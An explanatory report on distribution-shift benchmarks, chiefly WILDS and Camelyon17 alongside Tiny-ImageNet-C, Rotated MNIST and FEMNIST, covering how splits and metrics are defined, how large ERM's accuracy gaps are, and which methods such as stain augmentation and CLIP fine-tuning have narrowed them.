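# Distribution-shift benchmarks: what WILDS, Tiny-ImageNet-C, Rotated MNIST and FEMNIST measure, and their limits

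## What is a distribution-shift benchmark, and how is it scored?

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to label new inputs. Researchers usually test one by setting aside some of the examples at random before training, then counting how many of them the trained classifier labels correctly. This predicts later performance only if the data in later use resemble the training data, and often they do not. That mismatch is called distribution shift. A distribution-shift benchmark is a dataset whose test examples differ from its training examples in a known way, so that researchers can measure how much accuracy a classifier loses and whether another way of training would lose less. Of the four benchmarks in this report, WILDS is a collection of ten datasets from medicine, ecology, satellite imaging and other fields, while Tiny-ImageNet-C, Rotated MNIST and FEMNIST consist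 of small images of either everyday objects or handwritten characters.

### A tumour classifier in a new hospital

Camelyon17, one of the ten WILDS datasets, tests whether a classifier can detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. It contains 50 digitised microscope slides of thin, stained sections of lymph node, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals, cut into patches of 96 by 96 pixels. The classifier predicts whether the centre of a patch contains any tumour. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a standard neural network on 302,436 patches from three of the hospitals. It correctly labelled 93.2% of held-out patches from the same three hospitals, but only 70.3% of patches from another hospital. Random guessing would get 50%. Hospitals differ in their patients and in how they stain and scan the tissue, and earlier work on similar slides suggests that staining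 is the main source of variation.

Each hospital is an environment, which is a set of examples collected or produced under the same conditions. Environments are also called "domains" or "groups" in many papers. The 93.2% is in-distribution accuracy, measured on new data from the same distribution as the training data, and the 70.3% is out-of-distribution accuracy, measured on data from a different distribution.

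Both figures belong to a network trained in the ordinary way, by empirical risk minimisation (ERM). ERM pools all the training data and looks for the classifier $f$ with the smallest average loss,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its correct label, and the loss $\ell$ a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Nothing in the formula records which hospital a patch came from. Most methods designed for distribution shift do use that information, and ERM is the baseline they have to beat.

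The shift may not account for all of the 22.9-point gap between the two accuracies, because the new hospital's patches might be harder to classify, even for a classifier trained there. To separate the two explanations, Koh and colleagues moved one of the new hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. So about 12 points of the gap come from unfamiliarity with the hospital, and probably more, since the network had only one slide from there to learn from. The estimate is rough, because accuracy varied a great deal over the ten repetitions of each experiment. The in-distribution accuracy may also be slightly inflated, because the held-out patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, and neighbouring patches overlap.

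Ideally, researchers would always compare two classifiers on the same test data, one trained with data from the test environments and one trained without it. This requires many labelled examples from the test environments, and most benchmarks have too few to use some for training. For several WILDS datasets, including Camelyon17, the main in-distribution figure is therefore accuracy on held-out data from the training environments.

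### Two kinds of shift, written as mixtures

Call the distribution of inputs and labels in environment $d$ by the name $P_d$. Koh and colleagues write the training and test data as two mixtures of the same list of environments:

$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_{d} q_d^{\text{train}}P_d,\qquad P^{\text{test}}=\sum_{d} q_d^{\text{test}}P_d .$$

The weight $q_d$ is the share of the data that comes from environment $d$, and training and test data have separate weights. On Camelyon17, the training weights are positive for only three hospitals, and the test weight is one for a fourth hospital. Training on some environments to do well on environments not seen in training is called domain generalisation.

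In a subpopulation shift, every test environment also occurs in training, but in a different proportion. The task in CivilComments, another WILDS dataset, is to classify online comments as toxic or not. Its environments are the demographic groups that the comments mention, some of which are rare in the training data. A benchmark can combine the two kinds of shift. In the WILDS dataset FMoW, the test satellite images are from later years than the training images, but from the same regions of the world.

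ERM struggles with both because it in effect minimises $\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}R_d(f)$, where $R_d(f)$ is the average loss of $f$ in environment $d$. A rare environment barely affects this sum, and an absent one does not enter it.

Rotated MNIST shows how much a benchmark score can depend on the weight given to each environment. It rotates the handwritten digits of MNIST by fixed angles, and each angle is one environment. *Adaptive Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Marklund and colleagues, 2020) uses 14 angles from 0 to 130 degrees. Only 108 of its 32,292 training images (0.3%) are at 130 degrees, but each angle counts for a fourteenth of the test. All 14 angles occur in training, so this is a subpopulation shift, although later papers list the dataset among domain generalisation benchmarks. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) uses six angles and leaves one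 out of training, which does test domain generalisation. Accuracy figures for Rotated MNIST in different papers can therefore refer to different problems.

### What changes: the inputs, or what they mean

The mixture weights don't specify how one environment differs from another. A common division, set out for example in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025), separates covariate shift from concept shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation of input to label, $p(y\mid x)$, stays the same. Under concept shift, that relation changes. A new stain is meant to be a covariate shift, since it changes how the patch looks but not whether it contains tumour. Handwriting can produce concept shift. Zhang and colleagues show a character that could be a "2" or an "a" depending on who wrote it, so no single rule from image to label can be right for every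 writer.

The proportions of the labels can also change, which researchers call prior shift. This happens in *Ego4OOD* (2026), a benchmark of first-person video, when one recording location is held out for testing, because people do different things at different locations. Camelyon17 is designed to avoid it, with tumour in half the patches of every split.

The distinction between covariate and concept shift is less clear than the definitions suggest. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the usual definition of a change in $p(y\mid x)$ breaks down when the training and test inputs do not overlap. If no patch from the first three hospitals looks like a patch from the new one, there is no common $x$ at which to compare the two relations. Calling Camelyon17 a covariate shift then assumes that an expert would give the same tissue the same label whatever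 its stain, which is reasonable but cannot be verified from the data.

### Scores, splits and choices

A model tested in several environments can be scored by its average accuracy over all of them or by its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy in the environment where it does worst. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe the average as customary for domain generalisation and worst-group accuracy as customary for subpopulation shift. The two scores can differ widely. On CivilComments, ERM scores 92.2% on average and 56.0% on the worst group. For this dataset, WILDS reports the average as the in-distribution figure and the worst group as the out-of-distribution figure, so the "gap" is a different kind of quantity from the gap on Camelyon17.

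A worst-group score can reveal a failure that a good average hides, but it is computed from less data. In FEMNIST, where each writer is an environment, the smallest test writer contributed 140 characters, so one mistake changes that writer's accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Camelyon17 has only one test hospital, so its average and worst-group scores are the same.

WILDS uses one fixed split, so everybody trains on the same three hospitals and tests on the same one. This makes results easy to compare, but they depend on the choice of test hospital, and Koh and colleagues chose the one whose patches looked most distinctive. DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's collection of benchmarks for domain generalisation, instead leaves out one environment at a time, trains on the rest, tests on the one left out, and averages over all the choices. The average depends less on any one environment, but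 it requires a separate round of training for each, which is much less practical for hundreds of writers than for six angles.

Model selection comes before testing. Researchers choose hyperparameters, which are training settings such as how large a step the learning algorithm takes at each update, and decide which checkpoint, or saved stage of training, to report. They normally pick whatever scores best on a validation set, another portion of data kept out of training. In ordinary machine learning the validation set resembles the test set, but under distribution shift it can do so only if someone looks at data from the test environment, which is then no longer unseen.

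Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe three ways to select a model. The first pools held-out data from all the training environments, the second holds out each training environment in turn, and the third selects on the test environment itself. They call the third an oracle and do not accept it as a valid way to benchmark. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) allows only the first. WILDS instead supplies a separate validation environment, which for Camelyon17 is a hospital used for neither training nor testing. Koh and colleagues found that selecting on this hospital gave better test results than selecting on held-out patches from the training hospitals. Even so, validation accuracy there is a poor guide to test accuracy. ERM reached 84.9% on the validation hospital but 70.3% on the test hospital, and networks that differed only in their random starting point had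 similar validation scores but very different test scores. Because of this variation, submissions to the WILDS leaderboard are expected to include ten runs on Camelyon17, compared with three on other datasets.

So far the classifier has labelled each test image on its own. Test-time adaptation uses unlabelled examples from a new environment to adjust the model to it. (Domain adaptation usually means having such examples already during training.) Given only two images from the writer, Zhang and colleagues' adaptive model classifies their ambiguous character as a "2". Given 50 unlabelled images from the same writer, including other 2s and a's, it correctly classifies the character as an "a".

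As Zhang and colleagues note, adapting to unlabelled images helps only if their appearance carries information about how to label them. An adaptive method also uses information that plain ERM does not, which matters when comparing the two.

### How the four came to be used together

The grouping comes from that interest in adaptation. *Adaptive Risk Minimization* introduced ARM, a method that trains a model to adapt at test time. During training, the model adapts to a batch of examples from one environment without using their labels, and is then updated to reduce its errors on them. To test ARM, Zhang and colleagues wanted problems where unlabelled test data would be both available and useful. They thought existing benchmarks mostly assumed one fixed relation between input and label, which leaves little to gain from adapting. They also wanted tens to hundreds of environments, where DomainBed's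 datasets have three to six. They chose Rotated MNIST, FEMNIST and two sets of artificially corrupted photographs, CIFAR-10-C and Tiny-ImageNet-C. The 2021 conference version of the paper lists these test problems among its contributions and also evaluates ARM on WILDS.

*Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2024) reused the four image problems to test another adaptive method, which uses earlier unlabelled test images much as a language model uses a prompt. The paper added Camelyon17 and ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of everyday objects. Its main results table covers FEMNIST, Rotated MNIST, Camelyon17 and Tiny-ImageNet-C.

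Zhang and colleagues chose problems on which they expected adaptation to help, though they made their splits without regard to how any method performed on them. For WILDS, Koh and colleagues kept datasets on which ERM lost a lot of accuracy and left out several real shifts on which it did not. Nobody picked the four benchmarks as a representative sample of the shifts that occur when classifiers are used, so an average over them does not estimate robustness in general.

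The table describes the benchmarks as Gupta and colleagues use them, with Camelyon17 standing for WILDS.

| Benchmark | Input | Label | Environment | Are the test environments new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (WILDS) | Patch of a lymph-node slide | Tumour or no tumour | Hospital | Yes: one new hospital |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | Corrupted photograph, 64 by 64 pixels | One of 200 object classes | Type and severity of corruption | Yes, though 2 of the 22 are stronger forms of corruption types seen in training |
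| Rotated MNIST | Rotated handwritten digit | 0 to 9 | Angle of rotation | No: the same 14 angles in new proportions |
| FEMNIST | Handwritten digit or letter | One of 62 characters | Writer | Yes: 35 new writers |

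## What do the ten WILDS datasets test, and how are they split?

Camelyon17, which represents WILDS in comparisons with the other three benchmarks, is not typical of the collection. The other nine datasets range from wildlife photographs to Python code and have from 16 to more than 120,000 environments each. Only one of the nine uses the same metric as Camelyon17.

Koh and colleagues did not gather new data. They adapted datasets that specialists in each field had already collected, and worked with those specialists to decide what to keep. A dataset had to meet three criteria:

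- Ordinary models do much worse under the shift than without it.
- The metric and the split between training and test data reflect a real use of such models.
- The training data contain something from which a model could learn to handle the shift.

The last criterion, which Koh and colleagues call "potential leverage", means in practice that the training data come from several environments and include a record of which one each example came from. A model trained on slides from a single hospital has little chance of distinguishing that hospital's tissue staining from signs of disease, while slides from three hospitals at least allow a comparison.

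Koh and colleagues assess the real-world relevance of the data, the task and the split separately. A pedestrian detector trained only on daytime photographs and tested only at night would use real photographs for a real task, but the split would be artificial because any serious training set would include both. They think many older benchmarks also have artificial splits. Recolouring handwritten digits, or training on cartoons and testing on photographs, creates a clean shift that rarely occurs in practice.

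The WILDS datasets are also simplified, to make them easy to download and train on. In RxRx1 the task is to recognise which genetic treatment a group of cells received, and the WILDS version keeps only three of the six colour channels and the central part of each image. ERM classifies 29.9% of the test images correctly. In an earlier public competition on the fuller data, the best entrants were almost perfect on the same test batches. The two results are not comparable, because the entrants had larger networks and labels for some of the test images, and they exploited the fixed layout of the experiments. Still, a low score on a WILDS dataset does not necessarily mean that the underlying problem is that hard.

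| Dataset | Input | Label | Environment | Number | Split: training / validation / test | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Photograph from an automatic wildlife camera | One of 182 classes, mostly species | Camera | 323 | 243 / 32 / 48 cameras, at random | Macro F1 |
| Camelyon17 | Patch of a lymph-node slide | Tumour or no tumour | Hospital | 5 | 3 / 1 / 1 hospitals | Average accuracy |
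| RxRx1 | Microscope image of cells | One of 1,139 genetic treatments | Batch of experiments | 51 | 33 / 4 / 14 batches | Average accuracy |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Molecule, as a graph of atoms and bonds | Results of 128 biological tests | Scaffold (the molecule's core structure) | 120,084 | 44,930 largest / 31,361 next / 43,793 smallest scaffolds | Average precision |
| GlobalWheat | Photograph of a wheat field | Boxes around the wheat heads | Imaging session (place, time and sensor) | 47 | 18 in Europe / 8 in Asia and Africa / 21 in Australia and North America | Accuracy, averaged over sessions |
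| CivilComments | Online comment | Toxic or not | Identity mentioned, combined with the label | 16, overlapping | Random, by article | Worst-group accuracy |
| FMoW | Satellite image | One of 62 types of building or land use | Year and region | 80 (16 years × 5 regions) | 11 / 3 / 2 years, in order of time | Accuracy in the worst region |
| PovertyMap | Satellite image | Wealth index of a village | Country, and urban or rural | 46 (23 × 2) | 13–14 / 4–5 / 4–5 countries, in five versions | Correlation with true wealth, urban or rural, whichever is lower |
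| Amazon | Product review | 1 to 5 stars | Reviewer | 3,920 | 1,252 / 1,334 / 1,334 reviewers, at random | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |
| Py150 | Python code | Next token (word or symbol) | Code repository | 8,421 | 5,477 / 261 / 2,471 repositories, mostly at random | Accuracy on class and method names |

Most of these numbers come from the detailed descriptions of the splits, which sometimes disagree with the paper's overview of the datasets, though the differences don't affect any scores. The overview gives 2,586 Amazon reviewers, which includes the training reviewers but only one of the two held-out sets. All three sets add up to 3,920, the number also given in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021), which adds unlabelled data to eight of the datasets without changing the labelled data or metrics. For FMoW, the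 overview gives the size of the original collection, 523,846 images, which is nearly four times the 141,696 labelled images in the WILDS version. The repositories listed for the three parts of Py150 add up to 8,209, which is 212 fewer than the stated total, and Koh and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### Four splits in detail

The task in the original Camelyon17 challenge was to determine how far each patient's cancer had spread. Its training and test data both came from all five hospitals, and it was not designed to study distribution shift. Koh and colleagues changed the task and the split. They labelled a patch as tumour if pathologists had marked any pixel in its central 32 by 32 square as tumour. They kept the two labels equally common, and some slides contain much more tumour than others, so the hospitals contribute very different numbers of patches, with 34,904 from the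 validation hospital and 85,054 from the test hospital.

Camelyon17 has no in-distribution test set because Koh and colleagues saw no practical situation in which someone would have labels for a random selection of patches on a slide but not for the rest. The in-distribution accuracy of 93.2% therefore comes from a validation set of 33,560 patches. There is only one test hospital, and the choice of hospital can matter a lot. ERM's scores on the validation and test hospitals differ by 14.6 points, though early stopping on the validation hospital accounts for part of that difference. The WILDS team also advises against developing a method on Camelyon17 alone, even though it is quick to train on, because its test results vary so much between runs.

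iWildCam has far more environments. Its cameras stand in fixed places in several countries and take a short burst of pictures when something moves. Koh and colleagues assigned the cameras to training, validation and test at random, and kept each burst together so that near-identical pictures could not end up on both sides. Some cameras contributed a single image and one contributed 8,494; the median is 194. A separate in-distribution test set contains pictures from the training cameras on other days.

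About a third of the pictures show no animal at all, and "empty" counts as one of the 182 classes. A model could therefore reach a respectable average accuracy while failing on rare animals, which are often the ones that conservationists most need to count. For this reason the metric is macro F1. For each class $c$, let precision $P_c$ be the share of the model's predictions of $c$ that are correct, and recall $R_c$ the share of the true examples of $c$ that the model finds. Then

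$$F_{1,c}=\frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c+R_c},\qquad \text{macro } F_1=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}F_{1,c},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes present in the test data. A species with ten pictures has as much weight as "empty".

The size of the drop from familiar to new cameras depends heavily on the metric. ERM's macro F1 falls from 47.0 to 31.0 on a scale of 100, but its average accuracy falls only from 75.7% to 71.6%, so most of the loss seems to be on the less common species. A weakness of macro F1 is that it averages over different classes for different sets of cameras, because they record different species. For ERM, the validation cameras are harder than the test cameras by average accuracy (62.7% against 71.6%) but easier by macro F1 (37.4 against 31.0).

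FMoW (Functional Map of the World) tests a shift in time and compares accuracy across regions. The training images date from before 2013, the validation images from 2013 to 2015, and the test images from 2016 and 2017. All three sets include images from all five regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania), and the score is the lowest of the five regional accuracies.

That region is Africa, where ERM gets 32.3% of the later images right, compared with between 55.4% and 59.1% in the other four regions. On images from before 2013, accuracy in Africa is 69.1%, higher than in Europe, Asia or the Americas, so Africa is harder only on the later images. A lack of training data does not fully explain this, because Oceania also has very little and gets the best score on the later images. Koh and colleagues suggest that part of the cause is the mix of labels, since the African images include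 fewer recreational facilities and many more single homes. That difference alone would not explain why the model did so well on the earlier African images. The main FMoW score is in effect a score on recent images of Africa, and a method could improve it without doing better anywhere else.

The shift in CivilComments comes almost entirely from how models are scored. Koh and colleagues split the news articles at random, keeping all the comments on an article together, so the parts hardly differ. For scoring, they take eight identities that a comment might mention (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White) and divide the comments that mention each one into toxic and non-toxic. This gives 16 groups, and the score is accuracy on the worst of them. The groups overlap, because a comment about Black Christians mentions two identities. A comment that mentions none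 of the eight counts towards the average accuracy but belongs to no group.

Dividing each identity by label separates two opposite kinds of error. Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate on comments about Muslims and on comments about Christians, but its mistakes about Muslims are harmless comments that it flags as toxic, and its mistakes about Christians are insults that it lets through. If comments were grouped only by the eight identities, the classifier would look equally good on both. ERM is generally less accurate on toxic comments, which are a minority of the data. Its accuracy is only 57.4% on toxic comments that mention other religions, which is also the smallest group, with 520 test comments. CivilComments records which identities a comment mentions but has no information about who wrote it, so the score doesn't measure whether a classifier treats, for example, Black and White commenters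 alike.

### Harder, or only unfamiliar?

The new hospital's patches in Camelyon17 might just be harder, and the same doubt applies to other datasets. GlobalWheat's training images come from European fields, and its test images come from Australian and North American ones. Farmers in some regions plant wheat more densely, and overlapping heads are hard to separate, even for a model trained on many of them.

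Write $A(P\to Q)$ for the accuracy of a model trained on data from $P$ and tested on data from $Q$. The gap that papers usually report splits into two parts:

$$A(\text{train}\to\text{train})-A(\text{train}\to\text{test})=\underbrace{\big[A(\text{train}\to\text{train})-A(\text{test}\to\text{test})\big]}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}+\underbrace{\big[A(\text{test}\to\text{test})-A(\text{train}\to\text{test})\big]}_{\text{cost of the shift}}.$$

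The difference in difficulty can make the reported gap larger or smaller than the performance drop caused by the shift. Koh and colleagues describe five ways to obtain an in-distribution score, and only two of them separate this drop from the difference in difficulty.

The test-to-test comparison directly measures how much the shift lowers performance. It trains a second model on the same amount of data as the original, but from the test environments, and evaluates both on the same held-out test set, so the models differ only in their training data. None of the ten datasets has enough labelled test data for this.

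The mixed-to-test comparison is more practical. It moves part of the test data into the training set, usually in place of an equal number of the original training examples, and tests on the rest. Test difficulty is again the same for both models. The comparison may still underestimate how much the shift reduces performance, because the model trained on the mixture has to fit both kinds of data at once, with relatively little from the test environments.

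Train-to-train needs only one model and tests it on held-out data from the training environments, but it does not control for whether the test environments are harder. Koh and colleagues consider that acceptable for iWildCam and Py150 because they split hundreds of cameras and thousands of repositories largely at random, so neither side should be harder on average. That reasoning does not apply to Camelyon17, which has a single test hospital that they chose because its slides look unusual.

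The average comparison measures a model's average score against its score on the worst group in CivilComments, or on a reviewer near the bottom of its per-reviewer scores in Amazon. Differences in difficulty affect this result too. People may disagree more often about whether comments on one religion are toxic than about comments on another, and no model can then score equally well on both.

A random split pools the training and test data, shuffles them and divides them again. Koh and colleagues use it for OGB-MolPCBA, as earlier work on that dataset did. They could not use mixed-to-test because every scaffold in the official test set has only one molecule, which leaves nothing to move into training. The random split's test set contains different molecules from the official one, so this comparison does not hold difficulty constant either.

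### How much ERM loses

The table gives the main ERM results of Koh and colleagues, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Dataset | Comparison | Gap | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Train-to-train | 22.9 | 93.2 (5.2) | 70.3 (6.4) |
| iWildCam | Train-to-train | 16.0 | 47.0 (1.4) | 31.0 (1.3) |
| Py150 | Train-to-train | 7.5 | 75.4 (0.4) | 67.9 (0.1) |
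| FMoW | Mixed-to-test | 16.3 | 48.6 (0.9) | 32.3 (1.3) |
| GlobalWheat | Mixed-to-test | 13.7 | 63.3 (1.7) | 49.6 (1.9) |
| RxRx1 | Mixed-to-test | 9.9 | 39.8 (0.2) | 29.9 (0.4) |
| PovertyMap | Mixed-to-test | 0.15 | 0.60 (0.06) | 0.45 (0.06) |
| CivilComments | Average | 36.2 | 92.2 (0.1) | 56.0 (3.6) |
| Amazon | Average | 18.1 | 71.9 (0.1) | 53.8 (0.8) |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Random split | 7.2 | 34.4 (0.9) | 27.2 (0.3) |

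The standard deviations measure how much the score varies across repeated training runs of the same model, usually three, but five for CivilComments and ten for Camelyon17. They do not measure how much the score would change at another hospital or in another region. The exception is PovertyMap, whose five results come from different selections of countries, so its standard deviation mostly reflects which countries the model was tested on.

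On most of the datasets, the gap is many times larger than the variation between runs, so these models clearly lose performance. But the sizes of the gaps can't be compared directly across datasets, because some are in macro F1 and others in accuracy, and the comparisons in the second column measure different things. The gaps in the table therefore don't establish that the shift in CivilComments is twice as severe as the shift in FMoW.

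Koh and colleagues used the shifted validation data to choose hyperparameters and checkpoints for both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores. This lowers the in-distribution scores a little, but noticeably on Camelyon17. When they selected on patches from the training hospitals instead, in-distribution accuracy was 98.7%, and the standard deviation fell from 5.2 to 0.1.

For five datasets Koh and colleagues give both train-to-train and mixed-to-test results, so it is possible to see how much the choice matters.

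| Dataset | Train-to-train gap | Mixed-to-test gap |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 22.9 | 11.9 |
| GlobalWheat | 25.9 | 13.7 |
| FMoW (worst region) | 26.0 | 16.3 |
| RxRx1 | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| PovertyMap (urban or rural, whichever is lower) | 0.12 | 0.15 |

On Camelyon17, GlobalWheat and FMoW, the gap shrinks by between a third and a half when both models are tested on the same data. On RxRx1 it grows, because the in-distribution test images include slightly more of a cell type on which the model does badly, making the familiar batches look harder than they are. Train-to-train gaps can therefore be too large or too small, so a reader can't correct them by a constant factor.

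The average over environments also hides large differences between them. In GlobalWheat, the mixed-to-test gap is 1.2 points for a session in Saskatoon, Canada, and 31.0 points for one in Maricopa in the United States. Koh and colleagues could not say which features of the fields or cameras were mainly responsible.

Camelyon17's gap of 22.9 points is the one that later papers try to close. The mixed-to-test figure of 11.9 comes from an experiment that added one slide from the test hospital to the training set. That slide held about 6% of the hospital's patches, roughly 5,000, and made up less than 2% of the enlarged training set. More slides might have closed more of the gap, or the remaining 10 points or so might mean that the test hospital's tissue is harder to classify, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

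Nor is the figure of 11.9 itself precise. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.3 points without the extra slide and 9.8 points with it. With ten runs of each, the difference has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{6.3^2}{10}+\frac{9.8^2}{10}}\approx 3.7 \text{ points},$$

and a true value anywhere between roughly 4 and 20 points would fit the results. This only allows for chance in training. Koh and colleagues picked the slide at random and tried just one, so the effect of choosing a different slide is unknown.

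The Amazon gap needs a different correction, because each test reviewer has only 75 reviews and some would get a low score by chance even if the model were equally good for everyone. Koh and colleagues calculated that the reviewer at the 10th percentile would then have an accuracy of 65.4%, against an average of 71.9%, so chance alone would produce 6.5 of the 18.1 points. The rest is a real difference between reviewers, but little of it arises because they are new. For reviewers whose other reviews were in the training data, accuracy at the 10th percentile is 57.3%, only 3.5 points higher than for new reviewers, so a method that closed this difference would still leave most of the Amazon gap.

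All these gaps are also specific to the models tested. Koh and colleagues used standard networks of the time, such as ResNet-50 for the wildlife photographs and DistilBERT, a small language model, for the comments and reviews. They also tried three training methods designed for distribution shift, which mostly did no better than ERM.

### The shifts that WILDS leaves out

By design, WILDS contains only shifts that cause a large drop in performance. Koh and colleagues built it for developing and comparing methods, which they think requires a benchmark that is "non-trivial but also possible to solve". If ERM already does as well on the new data as on the old, there is no gap for a better method to close. This is a sensible way to choose test problems, but the ten gaps therefore don't measure how often shifts in real use do harm. A hospital installing a classifier from elsewhere cannot use 22.9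 points, or the average gap over the ten datasets, to predict its own drop in performance.

Koh and colleagues describe several candidates they rejected. According to the Stanford AI Lab's 2021 post introducing the benchmark, the team left out datasets on driving, policing and biology because it either saw no substantial drop in performance or found that differences in performance had causes other than the shift. The rejected datasets are not a representative sample of real shifts either, but they show that a change of environment that is obvious to a person can make almost no difference to a model's performance.

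BDD100K, a collection of images from car cameras, is the clearest case of shifts that do little or no harm. Models had to say which of nine kinds of object, such as buses, pedestrians and traffic lights, appear in an image. A model trained on a mixture of day and night images scored 87.1% on a similar mixture and 89.7% on images not taken in daytime. Another model, trained in New York, scored 87.9% there and 86.9% in California. Earlier studies of the same images had found that models do worse at night when they have to draw a box around each object or outline it. Koh and colleagues think the difference lies in the task, since noticing tail lights in a picture is easier than marking exactly where the car is.

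WILDS includes the shift between Amazon reviewers but not the shift over time. A model trained on reviews from 2000 to 2013 was at most 1.1 points worse on reviews from 2014 to 2018 than a model trained on those later years. A similar comparison on Yelp reviews found a drop of about 3 points in the worst year. The effect of shifts between Amazon's product categories varied by category. A model trained on four other categories was 75.2% accurate on clothing, shoes and jewellery, compared with 83.0% for a model trained on that category itself, but for most categories the difference was small or absent. Koh and colleagues do not rule out larger effects, because some categories had too few reviews to train a strong model for comparison.

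In the policing data, the model's precision differed greatly between racial groups, but distribution shift was not the reason. The task was to predict which of the pedestrians New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Koh and colleagues set the model's threshold so that it found 60% of all the weapons. Of the white pedestrians it flagged, 36.2% had a weapon, compared with 13.5% of the Black pedestrians it flagged. Training on Black pedestrians alone gave 13.1% for that group, when it should have helped if the problem were a mismatch between training and test data. A shortage of data was not the problem either, as more than 90% of the stops involved Black or Hispanic people. Koh and colleagues suspect that the records for these groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing, and methods for distribution shift could not correct that noise.

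Koh and colleagues could use test-to-test, the strictest of the five comparisons, for the policing data and the shifts over time, but not for any dataset they included in WILDS. The evidence that a shift did little harm is therefore sometimes better controlled than the evidence that a shift in WILDS did a lot of harm.

One candidate dataset was rejected despite showing a large drop in performance. It came from ENCODE, a project that maps where proteins attach to DNA, and the task was to predict a protein's binding sites in a new cell type. For the protein JUND, average precision was 54.1 on the cell types used in training and 42.9 on new ones. Training on the test cell type alone gave 62.4, which suggested that the model could not fit several cell types at once, even with data from all of them. Results also varied greatly between runs and between cell types. Koh and colleagues concluded that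 a training method designed for distribution shift was unlikely to help much, because the obstacle seemed to be the model or the input data.

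## What has narrowed the gaps on WILDS?

Most of the progress on WILDS since 2021 has been on three of its image datasets. Accuracy at Camelyon17's test hospital has risen from ERM's original 70.3% to as much as 97.1%, and several of the successful methods make the classifier less sensitive to the colour of the slides. Scores on iWildCam and FMoW have risen more slowly, mainly through larger pretrained models. On most of the other seven datasets, later scores are close to the original ERM results.

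### Camelyon17 and the colour of the stain

Pathologists colour tissue with the dyes haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The shades vary between hospitals. With only three training hospitals, some shades happen to occur with tumour more often than others. A network can learn this spurious correlation and then misclassify tissue from a fourth hospital.

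Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, tried to break the correlation with stain colour jitter, a technique that pathology researchers published in 2018. It works out how much of each dye is in a training patch, changes the amounts at random and rebuilds the patch. This preserves the shapes of the cells but makes colour a much less reliable clue to the label. Accuracy at the test hospital reached 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best of the other methods, which included general-purpose augmentations and several methods that penalise differences between environments.

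This is good evidence that staining causes most of the drop, since the technique alters little besides colour. The technique also did better than adding a slide from the test hospital to the training set; Koh and colleagues had reached 82.9% that way.

Less specific augmentation helps too. When Sagawa and colleagues applied random distortions to the training patches and blanked out random squares, accuracy rose from 70.8% (standard deviation 7.2) to 82.0% (7.4). The distortions include colour changes, which they say simulate differences in staining. The size of this gain is uncertain, because results on Camelyon17 vary so much between runs, and none of the general-purpose augmentations that Gao and colleagues tried exceeded 75.3%.

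Another remedy leaves the training images alone and corrects for the new hospital at test time. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each activation $h$ (an intermediate value in the network) as

$$\hat h=\frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the activation's mean and variance, stored during training, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every patch from the new hospital is a little pinker, many activations move in the same direction and the stored values no longer fit. Batch-normalisation adaptation recomputes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from a batch of test patches, which cancels much of any change that the whole batch shares. It needs no labels and no knowledge of dyes.

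Wizwand's page of published scores, *Tumor detection on CAMELYON17-WILDS (test)*, lists 70.3% for ERM and 87.2% for ARM-BN, the version of Zhang and colleagues' adaptive method that uses batch statistics. ARM-BN also trains the network on batches from one environment at a time, so the batch statistics may not account for the whole gain. Camelyon17 is a favourable test for this approach because half of its patches contain tumour, whereas a batch from a hospital's normal work might contain almost none. That batch's statistics would then differ for a reason unrelated to the stain, and correcting for the difference could remove useful information.

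Other methods learn from the training images how colour varies. ContriMix, for example, separates the tissue structure in a patch from its colour and other technical properties, then combines the structure of one patch with the properties of another. Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)* lists ContriMix at 94.6% and a vision transformer pretrained without labels at 95.4%. These figures need checking against the original papers because the page lists DenseNet-121, which is not a vision transformer, as the classifier for both entries. It also gives 92.1% for targeted augmentation, whereas Gao and colleagues reported 90.5%.

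The most surprising result came from fine-tuning CLIP without any stain-specific method. CLIP is a large model that OpenAI trained to match images from the internet with their captions. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large version, ViT-L/14, by continuing its training on Camelyon17's labelled patches. It scored 96.0% at the test hospital, and adding stain colour jitter raised this only to 97.1%. The standard errors over five runs were 0.2 points or less.

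That result helps to show how much of the original 22.9-point gap was due to harder tissue at the test hospital, which Koh and colleagues' experiments could not establish. The same CLIP model scored 99.4% on patches from the training hospitals, only 2.3 points higher than on patches from the test hospital, so the test hospital's tissue cannot be much harder for a model this strong to classify.

### General robustness, or knowledge of one nuisance?

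Stain colour jitter works because researchers already knew that colour varied between hospitals and should not affect the diagnosis. It is useless for wildlife cameras or product reviews. A high Camelyon17 score obtained this way shows that a classifier tolerates new stains, but provides little evidence about other changes, even within pathology. Colour is especially important in this benchmark because Koh and colleagues chose the only test hospital for the distinctive appearance of its images.

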